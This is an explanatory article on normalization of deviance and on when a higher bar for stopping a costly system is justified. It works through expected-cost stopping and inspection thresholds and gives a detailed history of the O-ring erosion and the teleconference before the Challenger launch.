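# Normalization of deviance and rising standards of proof when a shutdown is costly

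## What normalization of deviance means

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group comes to accept as normal what it once considered a defect or violation by its own standards. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the US space agency NASA and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. When some flights came back with damaged O-rings, engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable, and NASA launched again. By the middle of 1985 the damage was appearing on every flight, and the people responsible for the boosters took its regularity as a sign that they understood the joint. On 28 January 1986, after a cold night, a joint failed and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing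 all seven people aboard.

Safety specialists have since applied the term to medicine, aviation and computer security. It is relevant to any organization that would lose heavily by stopping, because such an organization may come to treat warning signs as normal and demand ever stronger proof of danger before it stops. Companies that build or rely on artificial intelligence are a recent example. Whether they show the same drift depends partly on what the term covers, and popular usage is considerably broader than Vaughan's.

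### The definition and the cycle

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled that she originally chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. She examined the three most controversial rule violations that a presidential commission had reported and found that NASA's rules allowed all three actions. She then started again and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, with access to an archive of more than 122,000 pages.

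Vaughan (1997) stated her finding most exactly in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article for wildland firefighters, where she explained what she meant by "normalized". A work group first regards some information as a signal of potential danger, which she glossed as "evidence that the design was not performing as predicted". After consideration, and in official decisions, the group reinterprets that information as "acceptable and non-deviant". Deviance here means a departure from the group's own prediction, whatever outsiders may think of it. The group does this reinterpreting openly, in meetings and signed documents.

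The same five steps recurred before launch after launch:

1. A returning shuttle showed something the design had not predicted.
2. Managers and engineers officially acknowledged it as a possible danger.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Managers and engineers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

If the shuttle came back safely, the decision to accept the damage became a precedent. Vaughan found that the first acceptance mattered most because it set a numerical engineering standard. Later reviews started from that standard instead of the design specification, which allowed no damage at all. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, likened the engineers' body of past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger departure.

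Small steps can add up to a large departure from the original standard. Suppose that a part should show no wear, but reviewers accept any wear within half a millimetre of the worst they have already accepted. After six rounds, they may be accepting three millimetres, even though no reviewer approved an increase of more than half a millimetre or had to decide whether three millimetres was safe.

NASA's engineers compared each flight with the last, but they also calculated safety margins, which indicated that the design could tolerate more damage than it had yet suffered. Normalization is therefore hard to tell from ordinary learning, in which people also revise their expectations when a machine behaves differently from the model. The two differ partly in what people have learned. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that, in both shuttle problems, engineers understood what was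 happening but never why. A safe return showed that the part had survived one set of conditions, but the engineers treated it as knowledge of what the part could survive.

### Vaughan's three-part explanation

Vaughan's explanation for why the cycle continued has three parts. The first, which she called the production of culture, is that the work group developed a shared belief that the joint was an acceptable risk. The pattern of information reinforced this belief. Some signals were mixed, with a damaged flight followed by several clean ones. Some were weak, because the circumstances behind them seemed unlikely to recur. Others became routine through repetition. Every mission in the programme had problems of some kind, so having one was not itself alarming. Engineers held this belief without managers forcing it on them, and those who opposed the final launch had themselves written the earlier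 analyses that recommended flying.

The second part, the culture of production, concerns pressure from schedule and cost. Vaughan wrote that NASA had promoted the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, and that further funding came to depend on keeping to the schedule. Managers and engineers had also been trained to treat compromise between cost, schedule and safety as routine. Perversely, as long as the group had strong quantitative evidence that the boosters were safe to fly, it could not interrupt the schedule for tests that might have shown why they were behaving oddly.

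Despite production pressure, NASA did halt launches, sometimes for months, when a fault could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle, as cracked parts and faulty wiring could. It kept flying when a problem was ambiguous and the vehicle seemed to be tolerating it.

The third part is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term in *System Effects* for the way organization structure and dependence on other people's information hid the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight. This did not require anyone to conceal anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but doubts about it were lost as information moved up the levels of review. Thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the highest. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, its outside safety panel inspected only at intervals,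 and both relied on the engineers to tell them what was serious.

Vaughan held that none of the three was sufficient alone. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who fought hardest against the launch, objected to her theory after reading the draft. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The complaint is fair, because nearly everyone in her theory conforms. The Columbia board adopted much the same explanation but insisted that individuals remain accountable.

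The evidence for the theory is detailed but narrow. Vaughan studied one organization, NASA, and knew that its story had ended badly, so she tried to offset hindsight by reading the documents in the order they were written. In 1996 she warned that NASA's unreformed system would produce another accident, and in 2003 NASA lost Columbia. The board's account of that loss closely matches her analysis, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. *NASA Cultures* (2006) notes that Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of the board's report.

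### Related theories

Several other writers have described slides of this kind, but they disagree about what deteriorates. The British sociologist Barry Turner compared many disasters in *Man-made Disasters* (1978) and found long "incubation periods" in which people ignored or misread signs of danger. Turner's term refers to a period of time, and Vaughan, who cited him, described one mechanism that can operate during it.

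In *Challenger*, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) describe the mechanism as "fine-tuning". Engineers and managers pursue partly inconsistent goals while trying to learn from experience, and repeated success changes what they believe about the odds of succeeding again. Their adjustments lower the real odds, and the process continues until a serious failure ends it. On this account, repeated success can lead to failure even when there is no anomaly to explain away.

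In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described everyday work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, an unbearable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from the first and workers push it away from the second, so it drifts towards the third without any official decision. Layers of protection make the danger worse in one respect, because when there are several barriers, a single lapse has no visible effect and nobody can see how close the boundary is.

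Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, studied the 1994 incident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. In *Friendly Fire* (2000) he described "practical drift", in which local practice slowly departs from written procedure. Each unit adapted the rules to its daily work while assuming that the other units still followed them. At NASA, by contrast, Vaughan found that managers had kept to the launch rules throughout, so an auditor who looked only for broken rules would miss the kind of drift she described, though they would catch the kind Snook found.

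### What the term does not cover

Misconduct requires people to know that they are violating a standard when they do it. NASA's top administrators are hard to classify. *The Cog in the Machine*, a review article, reports that they cut the budget for safety staff, reduced testing, ignored outside reviews, and put a schoolteacher and a senator on shuttle flights. Vaughan wrote that they flew civilians to manipulate public impressions of the shuttle's safety, which sounds like misconduct. Yet she also described them as people who took success for granted and were out of touch with the risks. They shared in the drift if they sincerely believed that spaceflight had become routine, but not if they doubted it and kept quiet. Ignoring a warning is consistent with either, so the classification depends on what they believed at the time.

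Carelessness is an individual's failure to take the care that colleagues still expect. In *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier discussed a Gulfstream jet that crashed on takeoff in 2014 after its pilots had repeatedly ignored procedures, checklists and warning signs. He described normalization as flagrant violations becoming normal although "everyone involved knows better". This is nearly the opposite of Vaughan's finding, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. The crash is hard to classify because two pilots shared the habit, which makes it more than one person's lapse. But Schneier doesn't describe an organization reviewing and approving the habit, so Snook's practical drift fits the crash better than Vaughan's cycle does.

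A deliberate, recorded acceptance of risk is the hardest to distinguish from normalization, because NASA recorded the risks it accepted. In 1981, before the first shuttle flight, its safety staff wrote a document called "The Acceptable Risk Process". They conceded that an experimental vehicle would always carry some risk and asked engineers to judge before each flight whether that risk was acceptable. NASA also granted waivers, which were signed exceptions to a rule, after an extra review. Members of the presidential commission were angry to hear that a manager had "waived" a launch constraint because they thought this meant he had ignored it, but Vaughan showed that he had followed the procedure.

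Signatures alone do not show that an organization accepted a deviation deliberately. To do so, it has to state the original standard, say how far the present situation departs from it, and justify the whole departure. In its paperwork, NASA justified each step by comparison with the one before. An organization can also openly require stronger evidence before stopping, on the ground that stopping has become more expensive. People can examine and dispute such a policy, which differs from a standard that slips while everyone believes it has not changed.

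### Four things that can shift

Talk of "slipping standards" runs together four changes that can happen separately.

1. What counts as normal. The range of results that people expect, and no longer treat as faults, grows wider. Before Columbia, NASA classed repeated strikes by foam debris as "in-family", meaning within past experience, although the design requirements ruled them out.
2. How a warning is read. The observation stays the same and its meaning changes. Before both shuttle accidents engineers met an event that at first looked like a strong signal, and after analysis they reclassified it as a weak one.
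3. How much proof is required. Decision makers ask for stronger evidence of danger before they will stop. Where this rise is unannounced, and no change in the stakes explains it, it is a creeping evidence standard.
4. Who must supply the proof. This is the burden of proof, the rule for what happens when nobody has shown either safety or danger.

The last two are easy to confuse, but the shuttle record supports one much better than the other. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, before both accidents managers held worried engineers to the "usual quantitative standard of proof". Engineers normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but now they had to prove that it was unsafe. The standard itself had not obviously changed. With little data, neither claim can be proved, so whoever has the burden of proof loses the argument. To an engineer arguing for a halt, this feels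 like a demand for more proof, but the remedy is different. Vaughan thought, with hindsight, that numbers were the right requirement for a decision to launch, but that engineers' concern and hunches should have been enough to hold back a launch.

A shift in what counts as normal can also shift the burden of proof. Once reviewers have formally accepted a risk, anyone who doubts it is arguing against a standing decision, even if the analysis behind that decision was incomplete. The engineers in both shuttle cases were in this position. Problem reports and risk classifications can show that people are accepting more as normal, or taking warnings less seriously, years before anything goes wrong. But a change in how much proof is required, or in who must supply it, may not be visible until somebody asks to stop.

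## When a higher bar for stopping is justified

When stopping becomes more expensive, an organization has good reason to want stronger evidence of danger before it stops. Anyone who suspects that the standard of evidence has crept up therefore has to ask how much it should have risen, and a simple model of the decision gives a rough answer.

### The stopping threshold

Suppose a company runs a system that may have a dangerous fault. Stopping the system costs a known amount, C. Continuing costs nothing unless there is a disaster, which has probability p and would cost L, so the expected cost of continuing is p × L. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, so the stopping threshold is p = C/L.

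If stopping costs $50 million and the disaster would cost $10 billion, the threshold for stopping is a 0.5% chance of disaster. Engineers who want a halt do not have to show that disaster is likely, since a 1% chance is enough. If the cost of stopping triples to $150 million because more customers have come to depend on the system, the threshold rises to 1.5%. The same 1% chance then no longer justifies a halt, even though the company cares as much about safety as before.

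The bar should fall, however, if the possible harm grows faster than the cost of stopping. If the system has spread so widely that a disaster would now cost $100 billion, the threshold drops to 0.15%, even with the higher cost of stopping. Growth usually raises both figures, so growth alone is not a reason to demand more proof. If stopping would cost at least as much as the disaster, no evidence can justify it, even proof that the disaster is certain. Managers who call a shutdown unthinkable are in effect claiming that it would cost this much, which is true for few of them.

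Doctors routinely raise or lower the probability of disease they require before treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) borrows a similar contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that when one kind of error is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too.

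### Pausing to inspect

The company can often pause to inspect before deciding whether to shut down. Suppose that an inspection costs c and always finds the fault if there is one, and that the company then stops. The company always pays c but pays C only if the fault is there, so the average cost is c + p × C. This is less than p × L, the average cost of going on, when p is greater than c/(L − C). If an inspection costs $5 million, the threshold is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, so evidence ten times weaker than a shutdown requires can justify an inspection.

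| Situation | Cost of stopping | Possible loss | Stop outright, rather than go on, above | Inspect, rather than go on, above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $50 million | $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.050% |
| Stopping costs three times as much | $150 million | $10 billion | 1.5% | 0.051% |
| The possible loss also grows tenfold | $150 million | $100 billion | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| Stopping costs as much as the disaster | $10 billion | $10 billion | Never | Never |

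If the cost of stopping a system triples, the standard of proof for a shutdown triples too, but the standard for an inspection barely changes. A company that has become more dependent on its system can therefore reasonably ask for more proof before shutting it down, but has almost no added reason to refuse an inspection. The exception is when pausing for the inspection also becomes more expensive, for instance because production has to halt while the inspectors work. In nuclear power, the dispute may be only about when to inspect, with nobody proposing to close the plant permanently.

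Real inspections miss faults and raise false alarms. Doctors face the same problem with diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single threshold for treatment with two, so that doctors do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one and test in between. The width of that middle range depends on the test's accuracy. In the company's case, an inspection that misses half of all faults is worth making when the probability of a fault is above about 0.1%, instead of 0.05% for a perfect inspection. If it also wrongly reports a fault in one sound system in ten, and so causes some needless shutdowns, the threshold rises to about 0.2%. That is still less than half the probability needed to justify an outright shutdown.

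### What a run of successes proves

These comparisons need a value for p, which managers often take from the system's record. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), by the physicist Richard Feynman, examined how NASA had done this. Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

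Challenger was lost after 24 safe shuttle flights. If the engineers were right that the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%. If management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was right, it was almost 100%. The record therefore favoured management's figure by a factor of only about 1.27. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in management's. It would have taken about 300 safe flights in a row to favour that figure by 20 to 1, and the shuttle flew only 135 times before it retired. A single accident is much more informative, because it is 1,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under management's.

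The record can also show how high the failure rate could have been. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the formula for small medical trials in which nobody has suffered harm. After n attempts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 24 flights this is about 12%, or roughly 1 in 9. At any higher rate, 24 safe flights in a row would have had less than a 5% chance. Carter and Woolson warn researchers not to infer from such a record that a treatment is harmless.

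But the 12% is an upper bound rather than an estimate of the risk, and an engineer who put it into the stopping model would halt almost everything new. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) caution in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds chosen for prudence can backfire in later decisions, and they recommend using all the available information instead. For the shuttle, that included the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk per flight.

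The flights also provided evidence about risk beyond the crews' safe return. Feynman argued that if the risk had been 1 in 100,000, NASA should have seen only perfect flights. It had seen damaged seals and other near failures, which pointed to a much higher risk. He compared relying on past success to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

NASA later recalculated the risk with the knowledge gained from 30 years of flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report on the space history site collectSPACE put the risk at 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including Challenger's last. If the risk had been 1 in 10 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights would have been only about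 8%, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculation is somewhat too pessimistic. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes.

### Limits of the model

For a rare disaster, p is often little better than an informed guess, and a very low estimate deserves particular suspicion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The correction matters little when the original estimate is moderately high.

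Past errors give a rough idea of how much to correct a risk estimate. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the shuttle's true risk before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. Nuclear reactors had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, roughly four times the rate that an early American risk study predicted. Three accidents are too few for a precise ratio, but an underestimate is plausible because analysts leave out dangers they have not thought of. If a company estimates a 0.2% chance of disaster, it is below the 0.5% threshold, but multiplying the estimate by four gives 0.8%, which is above it.

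One objection to such corrections is that nobody could ever launch anything if critics could always suppose a larger disaster or a hidden flaw. Price accepts that this is reasonable and answers that decision makers have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. This helps less when experts disagree, as Price acknowledges they do about the dangers of advanced AI. The inspection calculation offers a better answer, which is that a serious but uncertain worry can justify a cheap investigation long before it justifies a halt. Price's principle is also about when to take a risk seriously, which need not mean stopping.

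Another assumption of the model is that whoever decides will bear the whole loss. If the company in the example would pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion, with the public bearing the rest, its private threshold for stopping rises from 0.5% to 5%. If its liability were limited to $50 million, it would have no financial reason to stop on any evidence. But stopping can also harm outsiders, including people who have come to rely on an AI system. A halt can itself cause injury, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that emergency stops on escalators can do so. A complete calculation therefore includes the harm to outsiders from stopping as well as from continuing.

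British safety law corrects for this by weighting the comparison towards precaution. The workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), states in *ALARP "at a glance"* that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. A measure can therefore be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. The employer has to show the disproportion, so when the evidence is inconclusive the precaution goes ahead. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004) from the pipeline operators' association UKOPA expresses the rule as a "disproportion factor" by which costs must exceed benefits before an operator may refuse a measure. If a factor of three applied to the shutdown in the example, the threshold would fall from 0.5% to about 0.17%.

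Irreversible losses are harder to fit into the simple model. It treats a 0.5% chance of losing $10 billion as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of $50 million, which is sensible for a company that faces many such choices and can survive a bad result. It makes less sense when one disaster would destroy the company or kill people. A company that stops can usually start again once it knows more, and the model doesn't count this as a benefit of stopping.

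Some regulators therefore set limits that do not change with the cost of stopping. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year is "unacceptable". Under such a limit, an operator cannot argue that a shutdown has become too expensive.

### Telling drift from a justified change

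The turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines are a good test case, and Feynman traced how NASA changed its rule for certifying them. At first, two samples had to run without failure for twice the time NASA would certify, which gave a safety factor of two. The practice came from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which counted a cracked blade as a failure. Then engineers found cracks, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit. This removed the safety factor, and later experiments produced cracks after only 1,150 seconds. Finally, NASA counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

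Feynman conceded that the blades might be safe, since cracks might grow too slowly to break one during a mission. The case looks like drift because NASA changed the rule after the evidence had come in, and that evidence pointed to more danger. Regulators also relax rules in response to evidence, but HSE accepts a relaxation when sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly smaller than people had thought. The FAA was considering a rule that allowed for the time a crack takes to grow, but it would have required careful analysis, thoroughly tested materials and operation within known experience. The shuttle engine met none of these conditions.

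Whether anyone announced the change is also informative. An announcement lets others check the reasoning, though it does not make the change reasonable. NASA maintained that it had not abandoned its criteria, but Feynman concluded generally that, under pressure from the launch schedule, "the criteria are altered so that flights may still be certified in time".

That check starts with the stakes. If the cost of stopping has tripled and the possible loss has stayed the same, the bar may triple, but a tenfold rise needs another explanation. With the turbine blades, the possible loss had not fallen, and NASA was planning heavier payloads that needed more engine power, which was thought to crack blades in about half the time. The estimate of p also needs checking. Koessler and colleagues favour thresholds fixed in advance because companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight,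 but they warn that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that keeps its threshold at 0.5% but lowers its estimate of the danger from 1% to 0.3% will carry on as if it had raised the threshold.

Refusing a cheap test is perhaps the most telling sign, because a higher cost of stopping does little to justify the refusal. Feynman found no drift in standards for the shuttle's flight software, which an independent group tested as a suspicious customer would. Yet managers had recently suggested cutting back those tests as unnecessary so late in the programme. Refusal can be reasonable if a test is unreliable or requires a long and expensive pause. Managers can then estimate the test's cost and compare it with the expected benefit. In the example with a $10 billion disaster, even a 0.1% chance of a fault would make a reliable inspection worth nearly $10 million.

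## The Challenger launch decision

The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident is the fullest public record of how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to accept damaged O-rings, and of their argument about the cold on the night before Challenger's last flight. The commission is usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers.

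### The joint and its O-rings

Thiokol built each booster rocket in Utah as a set of steel segments and sent them to Florida by rail. Workers at the launch site stacked the segments, fitting the rim of each into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, closed the gap at each of these "field joints", and a layer of putty shielded the rings from hot gas. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the first ring, called the primary, into the gap within a fraction of a second. If the primary failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the joint.

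The booster's designers expected internal pressure to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at one and a half times the normal pressure and found that the joint opened instead. This movement, called joint rotation, could separate the secondary O-ring from the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable".

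*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, explains that Ray's superiors disagreed because full test firings had shown no leaks and because they assumed that Thiokol understood solid-fuel rockets better than Marshall did. Ben Powers, another Marshall engineer, recalled that the engineers accepted the joint and did the best they could with it after managers had turned them down "over and over".

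### How NASA accepted the erosion

Ships recovered the boosters from the sea, so engineers could examine the joints after most flights. Four of their findings did the most to change what NASA would tolerate.

| Flight | What engineers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (2nd) | Hot gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint | Marshall did not report it at the headquarters review for the next flight |
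| February 1984 (10th) | Burns on two primary rings, one of them in a field joint | Headquarters approved the next flight, accepting "some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985 (15th) | Soot had passed the primary ring in two field joints, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 (17th) | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; the secondary had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint and waived it for six flights in a row |

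The 1984 decision made a limited amount of erosion acceptable, rather than a defect. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. That left a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Rogers Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He divided 0.125 inches, the loss that a ring had survived in another test, by 0.053 inches, the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint. The flight reviews had instead based the margin on the worst erosion that Thiokol thought possible.

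The calculation also assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985, a primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal and eroded by nearly twice the calculated maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that this should have cast doubt on the same analysis for the field joints. Marshall's engineers had concluded instead that the preflight leak test was too weak to reveal a bad ring. They strengthened the test, and Mulloy applied the launch constraint only to the nozzle joint.

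Both organizations knew that strengthening the seal test could lead to seal damage in flight. Workers tested the seals by pumping gas between the two rings, and NASA had been raising the pressure since 1983 because the putty could hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which directed hot gas at the primary ring during flight. As the test pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% to 88%. The test was making this warning sign more common, which probably helped it look routine.

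After the January 1985 flight, the coldest so far, Thiokol told Marshall for the first time that cold made gas more likely to get past an O-ring. Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to one review, but the headquarters review received a single page that did not mention temperature. That spring Thiokol compressed pieces of O-ring between metal plates, then separated the plates about as fast as a joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

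Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his management in July 1985 that a failure in a field joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They recommended faster work on a repair but concluded it was safe to keep flying. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about low temperature from the conclusions. The repair went slowly, and in October a Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" Thiokol had assigned five of its 2,500 engineers to the repair full time.

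### The criticality rating

NASA rated each shuttle component by what would happen if it failed. The Rogers Commission defined a category 1 component as one whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and a category 1R component as one that had a backup. NASA rated the joint 1R in November 1980, even though, according to the accompanying text, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor had passed 40% of its maximum pressure. After further tests, Marshall concluded that it might not and changed the rating to 1 on 17 December 1982. The joint no longer met NASA's rule on backups, so it needed a waiver, which headquarters approved on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch.

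The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA later "demoted" the joint to 1R and closed the problem in the month before Challenger's launch. The Rogers Commission's report supports the second claim but records no return to 1R. The commission did find that several Thiokol and Marshall documents kept using the old label long after NASA adopted a stricter rating in 1982. Managers also testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work except when the parts fitted unusually badly. Thiokol asked to close the problem in December 1985, at Marshall's prompting, while the repair was still unfinished. Marshall's tracking staff recorded it as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, and Mulloy later called the entry an error.

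### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

High winds prevented a launch on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at that hour. In Utah, Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together, and they agreed that this was far colder than anything they had data for. During a short call with Marshall early that evening, Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon. According to the Rogers Commission, Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, took this as a recommendation to delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed study.

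The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected Utah, Marshall and the launch site. Boisjoly argued that cold rings would be harder and slower to seal, comparing this to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed late, the joint might open before the secondary could take over. He pointed to the January 1985 flight, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C) and the grease between them came back jet black. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

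This limit was easy to criticize because it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and that flight had come close to disaster. Lund was using past experience to set a limit, just as both organizations had done when they accepted erosion.

Mulloy replied that soot had also passed a primary ring on a flight in October 1985, at 75°F. Rings had sealed at 30°F in two tests on a laboratory rig, and he expected the secondary ring to work if the primary was slow to seal. He also objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. McDonald, who was Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, and others there remembered Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until "next April". Mulloy agreed he might have used such words. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's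 advice.

Mulloy's remark suggests that the two sides were weighing different consequences. The engineers were worried about the next morning's launch, and a delay of a day or two would have met their concern. Mulloy was thinking of a rule that might ground the shuttle for much of every winter. A short delay requires much weaker evidence than a permanent rule, but the participants do not seem to have considered the two separately.

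Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for boosters, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. He told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch. Kilminster told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

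Allan McDonald kept arguing at the launch site, telling NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. Later that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the next manager up, about ice and the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings.

### Who had to prove what

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He and his colleagues looked for proof that the motor would fail but found none. Boisjoly quoted a colleague's view that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Hardy thought the discussion resembled many earlier ones. In *Power to Explore*, Mulloy also denies that the burden of proof had shifted and says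 he never asked Thiokol to prove that the rings would fail.

Witnesses from Thiokol and from Marshall, its customer, both had reasons to remember the evening as they did, since each side could blame the other. But their accounts did not divide entirely by employer. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (Robison, Boisjoly, Hoeker and Young, 2002) quotes another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, who felt the call had been very much like a normal readiness review.

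Notes written that night are better evidence. William Riehl, a materials engineer at Marshall, wrote that he was surprised Marshall wanted to fly when Thiokol did not. His note confirms that the two had switched their usual positions, but not that anyone had demanded proof. Kilminster's explanation is more telling because he cited inconclusive data as a reason to launch, although the normal rule was to wait when data were inconclusive.

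### What the temperature data could have shown

By the end of the call, the argument about temperature had narrowed to two flights, one cold and one warm, in which soot had passed a primary O-ring. The Rogers Commission found that managers had looked only at flights with damage. Among those flights, damage seems to have little to do with temperature, because it occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included, since all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

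The boosters from one of those 20 flights sank, which leaves 23 flights whose boosters engineers could inspect. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250. The stronger leak test could explain part of this, since all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure. But six of the 15 flights with the stronger test had damage, and the chance that these six would include the four coldest was still only about 1 in 90 if temperature had made no difference. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence because the pattern was picked out afterwards, but the evidence is still much stronger than a comparison of two flights could provide.

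In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) fitted a curve relating O-ring damage to temperature, using only the 23 flights before the accident. They estimated that at 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch, the probability of a catastrophic failure was at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. On those figures, a delay was worthwhile unless it was more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The 13% is uncertain because it depends on extending the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but even a risk several times smaller would have justified waiting a day.

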